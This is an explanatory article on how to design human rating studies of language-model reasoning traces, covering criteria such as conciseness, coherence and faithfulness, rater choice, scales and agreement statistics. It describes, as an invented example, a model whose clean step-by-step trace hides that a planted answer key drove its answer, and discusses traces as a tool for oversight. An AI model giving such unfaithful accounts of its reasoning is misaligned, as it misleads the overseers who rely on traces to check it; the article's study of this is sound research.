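# Human ratings of language-model reasoning: conciseness, coherence and faithfulness

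## What people are shown and what they are asked to judge

Many language models now write out reasoning before or alongside an answer. Researchers and companies ask people to rate whether this reasoning is concise, whether the argument needs every step, whether each step follows from the last, whether the text reflects what led the model to its answer, and whether a competent person would have worked the same way. But one answer can come with several quite different texts, so a rating of one is weak evidence about the others.

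### How a model comes to write reasoning

The simplest way to get reasoning out of a model is to ask for it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, trace the practice to prompting methods from 2022, one of which consisted of little more than the instruction "let's think step by step". Written steps can improve a model's answers because once a subtotal, for example, is in the text, every following token can depend on it. Better answers were the original aim, and people began using the steps as explanations for human readers only later.

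Developers have since trained models to write out intermediate text before answering. They usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of text that preceded correct answers more likely. Because the reward depends on the answer, this step does not require the intermediate text to be readable or to describe the computation accurately. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite experiments in which models reached correct answers after intermediate text that did not have to mean anything to a reader.

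Later training can also affect the wording. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* describes how Alibaba trained its Qwen3 family of models. After the reasoning training, Alibaba taught the models to answer without reasoning when the prompt contains certain tags, then used reinforcement learning on 20 tasks, partly to match people's preferences. Alibaba did not specify whether the preference training applied only to the answers. The article assumes that it applied to the reasoning too. If so, some of the polish a rater notices in the reasoning may be there because training favoured text that people like.

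According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers who use its Claude models, the resulting text contains restatements of the question, attempts to answer it, checks of intermediate results and abandoned approaches. OpenAI gives a length of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem, and text at the upper end can take more than an hour to read.

### One answer, three texts

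In an invented example, a bakery sells rolls in bags of 6 and bags of 10, and a model is asked for the smallest number of bags that holds exactly 54 rolls. The model correctly answers seven. Any of the following might accompany the answer.

| Kind of text | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace: the full intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer | "54, bags of 6 or 10. Fewest bags, so tens first. 5 tens is 50, 4 left, no. 4 tens is 40, 14 left, not a multiple of 6. 3 tens is 30, 24 left, that's 4 sixes. 7 bags. Wait, all sixes? 9 × 6 = 54, works, but 9 bags. So 7." |
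| Reasoning summary: a shortened version of the trace, usually the work of a model, that users see in its place | "I started from the largest number of ten-roll bags and worked down until bags of six could make up the rest. That gave three tens and four sixes." |
| Post-hoc explanation: a justification that comes after the answer is fixed | "Seven is the minimum because larger bags mean fewer bags. Three bags of ten and four bags of six hold exactly 54 rolls." |

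The trace has two dead ends and a late check on buying only sixes. The summary reduces the dead ends to "worked down" and omits the check. The post-hoc explanation includes none of the search. A reader can use it to confirm that seven bags work, but would have to redo the cases the trace rejected to see that six would not.

The working shown in an ordinary answer is often a post-hoc explanation, written after the model has reached its result. In a sample from Anthropic's guide, a Claude model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of the trace ends with the result, 21, but the visible answer then opens with "I'll use the Euclidean algorithm" and sets out the method as if the calculation were still to come.

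### What current systems display

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI (the company behind the Grok models) all withhold the reasoning traces of their main commercial models and offer summaries instead. Their arrangements differ in ways that matter to researchers collecting study material.

OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra, and software developers using the model get a summary only if they request one. In the example in OpenAI's guide, the model is asked for the capital of France. Its answer is six words long, while the summary is more than seventy, most of them about keeping the reply brief and perhaps adding a hint of Parisian charm. None of that would help a reader check the answer. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining Too Much?* that in ChatGPT, the company's consumer product, the reasoning is typically behind a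 drop-down that users may not open.

No setting on Anthropic's models, including Claude Fable 5.2, returns the raw trace. Developers can get only a summary, which is written by a different model from the one that answers. Newer models leave the summary out unless the developer asks for it, while Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models include it by default. In these older models' summaries, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, so a set of summaries from several generations of Claude would mix two styles.

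Google's *Gemini thinking* page covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models. For these models, the API returns only summaries of the reasoning, and only on request. Google recommends that developers read the summaries to find out how the model reached a conclusion. Google's Firebase documentation describes the same option for "Gemini 2.5 and later models", which ought to include Gemini 4, although neither page names that model.

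Grok 4.7 also returns summaries, while the reasoning itself comes back encrypted. The sample summary in SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, last updated in November 2026, is about a projectile launched from a cliff. It is written in the first person, restates the problem, applies conservation of energy, works through the equations and includes "Yes, that makes sense" near the end. A rater could not tell from the wording that this is a summary rather than the reasoning itself. If a study doesn't report which of the two its raters read, its readers can't tell either.

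The companies give several reasons for withholding traces. Anthropic mentions preventing misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) warns that extracted reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities.

Chinese developers that publish the weights of many of their models are more open with traces. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an interface that returns the chain of thought in a separate field from the answer. The samples from its V4 model are terse, with steps such as working out tomorrow's date and then calling the weather function. Moonshot AI also returns the reasoning in its own field for Kimi K3, but says only that it "may be returned" for the flagship K3.1 Pro. Alibaba Cloud does the same for Qwen models, according to documentation that lists models of the Qwen3 generation.

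Users may not see a model's trace even when developers have access to it. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models with the raw trace available, but in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) it tells developers not to show the trace to end users. The trace may contain harmful content or repeat instructions that the developer meant to keep private. OpenAI recommends showing a summary instead, written by a second model that also blocks harmful passages.

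Researchers who want ratings of traces have to take them from models that most people do not use. Palod and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 and had GPT-4o-mini write the summaries, as a stand-in for what commercial products display. Fernandes and colleagues took full traces from gpt-oss-20b and summaries from GPT-5. They kept only problems on which the two models performed equally well, but a difference between trace readers and summary readers could still come from the model rather than the format.

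### Legible, plausible, faithful

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text. Plausibility is how convincing the reasoning seems to a reader, whether or not it is true of the model. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects what actually led the model to its answer. The first two depend on the reader as well as the text, and the same trace may be legible to a chemist and opaque to everyone else. Faithfulness is a relation between the text and the model, and no reader's opinion can alter it. (Some questionnaires use "faithfulness" for something else, consistency with the context, meaning that the reasoning agrees with the facts given in the question.)

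The bakery question shows that reasoning can be convincing without being faithful. Suppose the person asking adds a line at the end: "The answer key has 7." The model produces the same search through five tens, four tens and three tens, and answers seven. A researcher then deletes the line and runs the question many times, and the model nearly always answers nine. The answer key therefore produced the seven. The search is easy to follow, its arithmetic is correct, and it would convince anyone who checked it, but it is a false account of why the model answered seven. A rater who has only the text cannot discover this, because the evidence comes from the runs without the added line.

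A trace could just as well be faithful but impossible to follow, such as twenty thousand tokens of clipped half-sentences. In discussing oversight, Lim and colleagues say that even when a trace is accurate or faithful, users may find it hard to locate an error in it or decide how far to trust the answer.

Researchers who study readers no longer assume that traces are faithful. Lim and colleagues decline to treat traces as records of internal computation, citing earlier work that found such text unfaithful to the factors behind a model's predictions. Fernandes and colleagues describe traces as part of the user interface. Palod and colleagues object to reading them as "provenance explanations", or accounts of how the answer came about. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique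 that lets a model work partly outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. If the reports are right, even a complete trace from Astra would leave out some of the computation that produced the answer.

### Why people rate reasoning

When a company collects ratings to improve what its users see, it makes sense to show raters the exact text that users get, choose raters who resemble those users, and ask about legibility, conciseness and preference. In an experiment relevant to such a company, Fernandes and colleagues had 559 participants solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a model. People who saw a summary beside the answer trusted the system more, and found it more pleasant, than people who saw the answer alone. They did not solve more problems, but a product team might well keep the summary anyway.

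When developers fine-tune a model on worked solutions, they need raters who know the subject well enough to judge whether each step is correct. Faithfulness hardly matters here, because a solution can be correct however the model arrived at it. A mistake that the model then corrects would be clutter to a user, but it may be worth keeping as an example of how to recover. Legibility is also an uncertain guide. Experiments that Palod and colleagues cite suggest that models can reach right answers through text that means nothing to people. If so, raters who reject illegible examples may throw out some that would have helped.

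The remaining purpose is oversight. Safety researchers want to know whether a person reading a model's reasoning would notice a mistake or a harmful plan in time to act. OpenAI gives safety research as one reason for leaving the raw traces of gpt-oss accessible. A summary is poor material for this work because a second model has already removed some of the reasoning. Researchers also need more than readers' impressions of clarity. They have to know where the errors are and count how many of them readers find. If the trace is unfaithful, a reader can check every line and still learn little about what the model will do next time.

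Lim and colleagues found that these purposes conflicted within a single experiment. They showed 50 participants six formats of reasoning, some with a planted error. Participants preferred the formats that laid out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. With the preferred formats, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, and reported high trust and little willingness to check. The texts averaged just under four steps, so the results may not hold for a trace of several thousand words, where a plan at the top might help readers find their way.

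A summarizer that blocks harmful passages, as OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss, spares users text they should not have to read, and raters who compare the summary with the raw trace may well prefer it. But the summary then omits the passage that matters most to someone checking whether the model considered doing harm, so these two uses of a summary can conflict over a single sentence.

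## Choosing the criteria and wording the questions

A study's purpose narrows the criteria, but raters may not read the questions as the researcher meant them. An arithmetic problem shows how much depends on the wording. If three pens cost 2 pounds, what do 12 pens cost? Here are four invented traces.

| Trace | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Terse | "4 × 2 = 8. So 8 pounds." |
| Complete | "12 pens are 4 groups of 3. Each group costs 2 pounds. 4 × 2 = 8, so 12 pens cost 8 pounds." |
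| Repetitive | "12 pens are 4 groups of 3. Each group costs 2 pounds. 4 × 2 = 8, so 12 pens cost 8 pounds. Let me check. 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups, and 4 × 2 = 8. So the pens cost 8 pounds." |
| Fluent, with a false premise | "Each pen costs 2 pounds, and we are buying 12 of them. 12 × 2 = 24, so the 12 pens cost 24 pounds." |

### Conciseness and step necessity

Reasoning is concise when it contains nothing that the reader doesn't need to follow and check the argument. If raters are asked only "Is this reasoning concise?", many will judge its length. A more usable question is "Could you delete anything here and still follow and check the argument? If so, mark it." Raters can answer this from the text alone, although a mathematician will mark more than a schoolchild. In the repetitive trace, most people would mark everything from "Let me check" onwards. The terse trace gets full marks, even though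 its reader has to work out where the 4 came from, because missing steps don't count against conciseness.

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a set of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning and tests them against expert ratings. The experts checked each step for redundancy, meaning true information that the question does not require, and separately for repetition of an earlier step. A remark that one pen costs about 67 pence would be redundant in the complete trace, and the second "4 × 2 = 8" in the repetitive trace is a repetition. Across 965 pieces of reasoning, mostly from GPT-3, the experts found redundancy in 86, repetition in 10 and missing steps in 396. Reasoning models now check their own work much more often, so the same questions would probably give very different proportions today.

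*ChainPrune* (2026) instructs a model to classify steps, with one label for both kinds of surplus. The model must choose exactly one label per step, so it could label a repeated mistake either "faulty" or "redundant".

Step necessity is whether the argument, or the model's answer, would fail without a given step. Raters can judge the argument from the text. It is safer to ask them "Does this step add something that the argument needs and that earlier steps have not already supplied?" than "If you cover this step, does the conclusion still follow from the rest?" The second question fails when a step occurs twice. In the repetitive trace, a rater can cover either instance of "4 × 2 = 8" and rely on the other, so neither counts as necessary.

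A step can add nothing to the argument and still be useful to the reader. For example, "That seems right, since 12 pens should cost more than 3" may help someone check the answer. Raters can't tell by reading whether the model's answer would have been wrong without a particular step, so a researcher has to run the model again without that step to find out.

### Why a model might do the sum twice

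A reader who reaches the repeated check can already see that the first calculation is correct. When the model generates the check, though, its first result may be wrong. Suppose a model gets 5 of every 100 attempts at the pens problem wrong, and a second pass corrects 4 of those 5 without changing any correct answers. Checking every time raises accuracy from 95% to 99%, although in 95 of the 100 traces the reader sees a correct sum done twice.

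Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe two steps in a model's solution to a competition geometry problem that look equally important on the page but had very different effects. They restarted the model many times from just before and just after each step, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one step, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem and would check again, which had no effect on the probability of reaching that answer. In a later step, it wrote that it might have gone wrong with the coordinates of point A. This exposed a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%.

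A step can also be necessary to the written argument without being necessary for the model to reach its answer. Du and colleagues describe a strong model that evaluates a logical expression and gets the right answer from wherever they restart it. A step that works out part of the expression then has no measured effect, although the written argument would be incomplete without it.

### Logical coherence

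Reasoning is logically coherent if each step follows from earlier ones without contradiction or gap. A usable question has two parts: "Does this step follow from the question and the steps before it? If not, is the step wrong, or is something missing?" A rater who knows the subject can answer from the text alone.

The second part matters because an error and a gap are different failures. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, survey the criteria researchers have used and sort them into four groups. Groundedness is whether a step is true to the question and any evidence supplied with it. Validity is whether the step is free of errors. Coherence, in their narrower sense, is whether earlier steps supply what the step relies on, and utility is whether the step contributes to the correct answer. In the terse trace, "4 × 2 = 8" is valid but incoherent in this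 narrower sense, because no earlier step shows where the 4 comes from.

How large a gap must be before it counts is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the step "A part of something is present in that something", which is labelled necessary in one dataset and unnecessary in another. Raters would disagree in the same way about "Each group costs 2 pounds", since it mostly repeats the question. The instructions can settle this in advance, for example by letting a step use any fact in the question without restating it.

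The instructions should also cover wrong steps that the model later withdraws. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing metrics would give such steps low scores for validity and utility, even if the correction was right. Raters could mark the step as wrong but count it against the argument only if a later step relies on it.

Questionnaires often combine coherence with other qualities. In Golovneva and colleagues' questionnaire, the top coherency score for a whole response meant "easy to parse", which is close to legibility, while the coherency question about individual steps concerned errors of deduction. In *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025), raters said how far they agreed that the steps had a "clear, logical, and internally consistent structure", which left no good answer for someone who found the reasoning logical but unclear.

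*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) defines coherence partly as keeping to one ethical framework. That may suit a study of how models switch between frameworks, but a person who weighs a duty against its consequences would score lower even if they never contradicted themselves. The example for a low score combines several switches with contradictory reasoning, so raters have little guidance on how to score a trace that switches frameworks but stays consistent.

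Reasoning can be sound at each step and still not establish the answer. A model might correctly work out that 6 pens cost 4 pounds and then state that 12 cost 8, without linking the two. The annotators in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) therefore judged the soundness of each step separately from whether the reasoning addressed the right question and supported the answer. In the pen example, annotators could also be asked, "Taken together, do these steps establish the price of 12 pens?"

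Checking whether the final answer is correct is a poor substitute for asking these questions. Lee and Hockenmaier report that, on one set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, 51.8% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Raters do not have to check everything themselves, however. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends explicit tests over judgements of plausibility wherever possible. A program can verify that 4 × 2 = 8, for example, so raters can spend their time on the missing 4.

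### Consistency with the context

To judge consistency with the context, raters can answer "Does the reasoning change a fact in the question, or rely on one that the question does not supply?" They need only the question and the text of the reasoning. The fluent trace treats the price of three pens as the price of one. Every later step follows from that mistake, so a rater who doesn't check the trace against the question may find nothing wrong.

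Added facts are harder to judge than altered ones. For example, a trace might assume that a shop gives a discount on 12 pens, which is plausible but not stated in the problem. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, annotators could use general knowledge to understand the text but not to fill in facts that the evidence did not support. Without such a rule, some raters would accept the discount as common sense. Golovneva and colleagues used separate questions for contradicting the context and for adding irrelevant or wrong information, which makes it easier to tell what a rater objected to.

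Other schemes make that harder. The factuality criterion in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) requires each step to be both factually correct and grounded in the problem, although a statement can easily be one without the other. The "incorrect premise" option that Lim and colleagues gave their participants covers both facts that contradict the problem and facts that contradict an earlier step. In this section's terms, the first is a failure of consistency with the context and the second is a failure of logical coherence.

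### Faithfulness, and three meanings of the word

No reader can judge faithfulness from the text alone, as the bakery question showed. Raters who see only the trace can usefully answer at most "How convincing do you find this as an account of how the model reached its answer?", and the researcher should report the result as plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called it dangerous to conflate plausibility with faithfulness, and suggested that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

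Raters can do more if the researcher gives them evidence from other runs. For the bakery question, they could read how the model's answer changed without the answer key, and then say whether the reasoning acknowledges the key. They can tell this from the written reasoning, and the researcher can combine their responses with the evidence from the runs to judge faithfulness.

"Faithfulness" has at least three meanings in published questionnaires and rating schemes. The first is consistency with the context. In *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)*, the faithfulness item covers whether a trace "accurately reflects the information provided in the question" and avoids unsupported claims. Annotators for *GRACE* (2026) labelled each step of reasoning over a source text as faithful or unfaithful, and those in *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) scored faithfulness against a body of evidence. Lee and Hockenmaier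 report that the most common definition is consistency with the question or with earlier steps.

ROSCOE has automatic scores with the same name. For each step, a program finds the most similar sentence in the question, converts the similarity to a number from 0 to 1, and averages over the steps:

Faithfulness-Step = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2

Here N is the number of steps, hᵢ is a step, sⱼ is a sentence in the question, and cos measures how similar the two are in meaning, as represented by a language model. "Each pen costs 2 pounds" is very similar to "3 pens cost 2 pounds", so the false premise might well get a high score.

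The second meaning of faithfulness concerns how the text relates to the model. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) told annotators to judge whether a trace reflected the model's internal reasoning, though the paper acknowledges that nobody can observe that reasoning.

The third meaning is closer to general quality. In *Reasoning Aware Self-Consistency*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed a method for choosing among several traces that a model writes for one question. They report human "faithfulness" scores of 4.7 out of 5 for the traces their method chose and 4.0 for randomly chosen traces with the correct answer. Each score averages two ratings, overall quality and coherency. Neither rating concerns what led the model to its answer, though the method may well have picked better explanations. The questionnaire in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve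 LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) falls between these meanings, with one faithfulness item about gaps and another about agreement with the given facts.

Raters could judge the fluent pens trace differently depending on which meaning of "faithful" they use. It is unfaithful to the question because it changes the price. But if the model did misread the price and multiply by 12, the trace faithfully describes how it reached 24. A questionnaire can avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the word "faithful" and stating which comparison the rater should make. On the scales that Wan and colleagues used, a rater might give the trace 2 for quality, as mostly incorrect, and 5 for coherency, for an average of 3.5.

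### Likeness to human practice

Likeness to human practice is whether the steps resemble those a competent person would take on the same problem. Raters could answer "Would a competent person solving this on paper take these steps, in roughly this order?" To do so, they need to know how people solve such problems as well as read the text. Many people learned to find the price of one pen first and then multiply. A rater who always works that way may mark down a solution that uses groups of three, even though finding the price of one pen is awkward here because it costs two-thirds of a pound. The instructions should therefore say whose practice is the standard and that several methods can count as normal.

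"Does this sound human?" is a worse question, because "Let me check" sounds human whatever follows. When Wan and colleagues needed human-like reference solutions, their annotators considered whether the steps were natural, logically ordered, complete enough and suitably detailed. These criteria are sensible, but logical order and completeness largely overlap with coherence. A trace may score well on these criteria simply because it is well written.

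### The criteria beside two earlier schemes

The table sets the criteria beside the survey's categories and the ROSCOE rater questions.

| Criterion | Lee and Hockenmaier | Rater questions of Golovneva and colleagues | Answerable from the text alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | Informativeness, which they link to utility | Redundancy, repetition | Yes |
| Step necessity for the argument | Utility, as progress along a correct solution | Redundancy, repetition | Yes |
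| Step necessity for the model's answer | Nearest is utility, as the chance of reaching the correct answer | None | No |
| Logical coherence | Validity, coherence | Coherency and logic, missing step, arithmetic | Yes, with knowledge of the subject |
| Consistency with the context | Groundedness | Factuality, hallucination | Yes, with the question alongside |
| Faithfulness | No category of its own | None | No |
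| Likeness to human practice | None | None | Partly |

The survey mentions faithfulness to the model's internal reasoning, but treats a final answer that the earlier steps don't support as a failure of coherence. That test would miss the bakery trace, where the steps do support the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier wrote mainly about automatic evaluation and acknowledge that they do not fully cover human judgement. Their categories help separate kinds of error, but a questionnaire designer still has to write the questions.

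### Scoring the four traces

These are illustrative scores for the pens, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Criterion | Terse | Complete | Repetitive | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Step necessity for the argument | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Logical coherence | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Consistency with the context | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Likeness to human practice | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
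| Average of the five | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Step necessity for the model's answer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Faithfulness | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

If a researcher reported only the average as an "interpretability" score, the trace with the wrong price would score higher than the one that finds the right price and checks it. The ranking also depends on how many similar questions the questionnaire contains. Here, conciseness and step necessity both penalize the repeated check. Without the step necessity row, the ranking reverses even though the other ratings are unchanged: the repetitive trace averages 3.75 and the false-premise trace 3.25.

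An average also hides what needs fixing. An instruction to write less would help the repetitive trace but could make the terse one, which needs another line, even harder to follow. Averaging can conceal disagreement between raters too. The average would be the same if one rater gave the false-premise trace 5 for coherence and 1 for consistency, and another gave it 1 and 5 because they blamed the reasoning for the wrong total.

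Tests of automatic evaluators give some further support for scoring the criteria separately. Lee and Hockenmaier found that how well evaluators judged groundedness correlated only weakly with how well they judged validity, whereas success at judging validity correlated strongly with success at judging coherence. Human raters may differ from automatic evaluators, but a pilot study could show which questions raters treat as the same, and the researcher could then drop one of each pair.

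Researchers who need a single score can ask raters for an overall judgement. Golovneva and colleagues had raters score overall quality from 1 to 5, and *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* had raters choose the more helpful of two traces before rating each one separately. An overall judgement leaves raters to decide how much a false premise matters compared with a repeated calculation, and the separate scores can help explain their choice.

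## Choosing the material, the raters and the scale

Even well-worded questions produce useless ratings if nearly every trace in a study is good or if the raters can't follow the mathematics, because the scores then differ little whatever the quality of the reasoning.

### Which problems and traces

Problems should be hard enough that the reasoning sometimes goes wrong, but not so hard that raters can't tell when it has. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, studied whether written reasoning helps people judge a model's answers. They chose 40 answers, half of which were wrong, to competition mathematics problems of medium difficulty. A model had already judged each answer without seeing any reasoning, and had misjudged half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. The set therefore included both errors the model had caught from the answer alone and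 errors it had missed.

A balanced set of correct and incorrect answers tests whether raters can tell good reasoning from bad. If 90% of the answers were correct, a rater who accepted everything would be right 90% of the time. But a company that wants to know what its users experience needs a random sample of real conversations, in which most answers may well be correct.

Researchers comparing two models can choose traces that are otherwise as similar as possible. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning styles of two models that had the same base architecture and produced traces of similar, moderate length. They took 34 traces from each model, with up to two correct and two incorrect answers for each type of inference.

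### Showing or hiding the correct answer

Raters who don't know the correct answer are in the same position as users, so their scores show how convincing the reasoning is. For that reason, Zhu and colleagues hid the correct answer from their participants, who had to decide whether each answer was right.

Raters can find mistakes more easily when they know the answer. The annotators for *OMIBench* (2026), a collection of olympiad-level problems, could see the correct answer and any official solution while they checked and corrected solutions written by models. Showing annotators the answer makes sense when the aim is to produce reliable worked solutions.

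Knowing the answer can also affect the other ratings. Raters who know that the 12 pens cost 8 pounds will look for the fault in the false-premise trace and may mark it down on every criterion, including conciseness. They may also forgive a missing step in a trace whose answer they know is right. Researchers who need both kinds of judgement can collect a first set of ratings with the answer hidden, then reveal it and ask again. The difference between the two sets shows how much knowing the answer affected the ratings.

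A related choice is whether to hold correctness constant. *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) compares reasoning from four methods, using 50 problems per subject area that all four had solved. Raters therefore couldn't prefer a method just because it was right more often. But this excludes problems that any of the four methods failed, so it removes the hard ones, where differences in reasoning probably matter most. In social science, one method's reasoning still averaged 126 tokens and another's 50, so the experts may partly have been ranking length.

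Researchers can instead include both right and wrong answers and report the ratings for each separately. This is better for studies of oversight, because a format that makes correct reasoning pleasant to read may make incorrect reasoning just as pleasant.

### One kind of trace per rater, or several

Suppose one rater gives most texts a 4 and another gives most texts a 2. If the first reads only summaries and the second only full traces, summaries will seem two points better even if neither rater prefers them. When every rater reads both kinds, these differences in scoring largely cancel out, and the study needs fewer raters. Lim and colleagues took this approach with their six formats.

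The drawback is that raters who see several kinds can guess what the study is about, and a rambling trace looks worse right after a crisp one. Raters also remember problems they have already seen. Zhu and colleagues gave each participant eight answers alone and eight with reasoning, but never the same problem both ways. They prepared a different set for each participant and arranged the sets so that every answer would appear at least three times in each condition. That is enough to compare the conditions overall, but not to say much about any one answer.

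Giving each rater only one kind of trace is closer to ordinary use, since most people see whatever format their product uses. It also avoids the risk that seeing one format changes how a rater reads another. A rater who has just seen a numbered list of steps may look for the same steps in an unstructured trace.

Researchers should hide the source of a trace from raters, whichever design they choose. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of models reflected the users' expectations more than the models' performance. Removing the model's name may not be enough if the layout reveals it. In the comparison of four methods, the new method produced text in a recognizable format, so the researchers showed only the reasoning part and added a standard closing sentence. By contrast, the form used in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* showed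 raters the category that their ratings were supposed to distinguish, printed above each trajectory (the sequence of steps a model took through a moral problem).

### Scores or side-by-side choices

Scoring each trace measures how good it is, provided that raters use enough of the scale. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade other models' responses, using reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 as examples. To check the traces, they rated a sample themselves on two three-point scales. For logical coherence, 3 meant no missing steps, contradictions or unjustified jumps, 2 allowed minor gaps, and 1 meant the trace was illogical or disjointed.

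Four of the study's five annotators scored traces, between 10 and 28 each. Their averages were 2.9 for factual correctness and 2.8 for coherence, and one annotator gave every trace a 3 for correctness. These high scores may have been deserved, since the researchers had already discarded traces that ended in the wrong grade. But because the maximum score is 3, a method that produced better traces could raise the coherence average by only 0.2. The annotators were also rating material for their own paper, which is a reason to use outside raters.

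A longer scale doesn't necessarily help. In the moral reasoning study, three graduate assistants rated coherence from 0 to 100. Each rated 30 trajectories, 20 of which were common to all three. Their 90 ratings included only nine different numbers, and 35 were exactly 80. The instructions tied scores to how often a trajectory switched between ethical frameworks, from 85–100 for no switches down to 20–50 for three or more, but only 23 ratings fell in the prescribed range. Average scores for the study's three categories of trajectory, from no switching to constant switching, were 81.2, 81.3 and 81.2.

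The raters may not have cared about switching between frameworks, or they may not have noticed it, because the form didn't show which framework each step used. A direct question such as "Does the reasoning change its ethical standard between these two steps?" would have distinguished between these explanations better than an overall score.

Comparing traces side by side avoids the crowding at the top of the scale, because two traces that would both get a 3 can still be ranked first and second. In the comparison of four methods, three experts ranked four pieces of reasoning for each problem. The researchers combined the rankings with a Borda score, which gives more points for higher places. With four texts, first place might earn 3 points and last place none.

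Rankings, by contrast, don't show how good a trace is, because the best of four bad traces still comes first. Raters must also order nearly identical traces unless ties are allowed, and long traces are hard to keep in mind at once. When there are only two short texts, a sensible compromise is to ask raters which is better on one named criterion, allow "no difference" as an answer, and then ask them to score each one.

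### Lay readers or experts

Experts catch errors that other people miss, but they also fill gaps without noticing. A mathematician who reads "4 × 2 = 8" in the terse pens trace may automatically fill in where the 4 came from and call the reasoning complete. The best raters for legibility are therefore people like the intended readers, but logical coherence needs raters who could solve the problem themselves.

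Credentials are a rough guide to whether raters can judge the reasoning, and a test is better. Annotators for *OMIBench* were graduate students or specialists with experience of academic competitions. They also had to study written guidelines and agree with expert answers on at least 80% of a 30-item test. Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates through a six-problem test, in which candidates judged a model's answers and found the step where any error occurred. To qualify, candidates had to get the easy problem and at least four of the five harder ones right.

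Screening like this removes people who would only be guessing, but it also changes who the results apply to. The students who passed judged about 84% of answers correctly without seeing any reasoning. People who need an explanation to judge an answer may react to it quite differently.

### Order and fatigue

Raters settle into a standard over the first few traces and get tired towards the end, so if every summary comes before the full traces, comparing the two also compares fresh raters with tired ones. Researchers can start with a few practice traces and put the rest in a different random order for each person. They can also show one trace twice, near the beginning and near the end, to check whether a rater's standard has changed.

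Zhu and colleagues ran sessions of 45 to 50 minutes. They alternated answers with and without reasoning, and included one easy item to check that participants were paying attention. A warning appeared after three minutes on an answer, and the system moved on after four. Participants rated their confidence and the helpfulness of the reasoning only after their verdict was locked, so the ratings couldn't influence it. They could not use scratch paper or calculators, which kept the conditions equal but prevented them from checking sums the way many people would.

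Participants earned 60 to 100 yuan, depending mainly on accuracy. The researchers could also pay participants less if their ratings hardly varied. This discourages careless clicking, but it also penalizes anyone who finds every explanation equally helpful.

Rating sixteen answers took most of an hour, though only eight included reasoning. The longest traces from current models each take more than an hour to read, so a study of them would need several sessions or raters who read only part of a trace. The assistants in the moral reasoning study had three to four hours of work across three tasks, and tiredness might explain some of those repeated 80s.

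### How far raters agree

Once the ratings are in, the researcher has to find out whether the raters were responding to the same thing. Inter-rater agreement is how much more the raters agree than they would by chance, for example when two raters label 20 traces as concise or not.

| | B: concise | B: not concise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: concise | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| A: not concise | 2 | 1 | 3 |
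| Total | 16 | 4 | 20 |

They agree on 15 of the 20 traces, or 75%. But both say "concise" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they labelled traces at random. A says "concise" 85% of the time and B 80%. By chance, both would say it for 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of traces, and both would say "not concise" for 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%. Chance agreement is therefore 71%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the raters actually covered:

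κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.14

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low figure here makes sense because six of the traces got a "not concise" label from at least one rater, and the raters agreed on only one of those six.

Kappa also depends on the material. If the raters had agreed that 8 traces were concise and 7 were not, with the same five disagreements, they would again agree on 75%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.5. A low kappa may therefore mean only that nearly all the traces were alike, so the full table is worth reporting beside it.

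Cohen's kappa works for two raters who label the same items. Most studies have more raters, and not everyone sees every trace. Krippendorff's alpha handles both complications by counting disagreements:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

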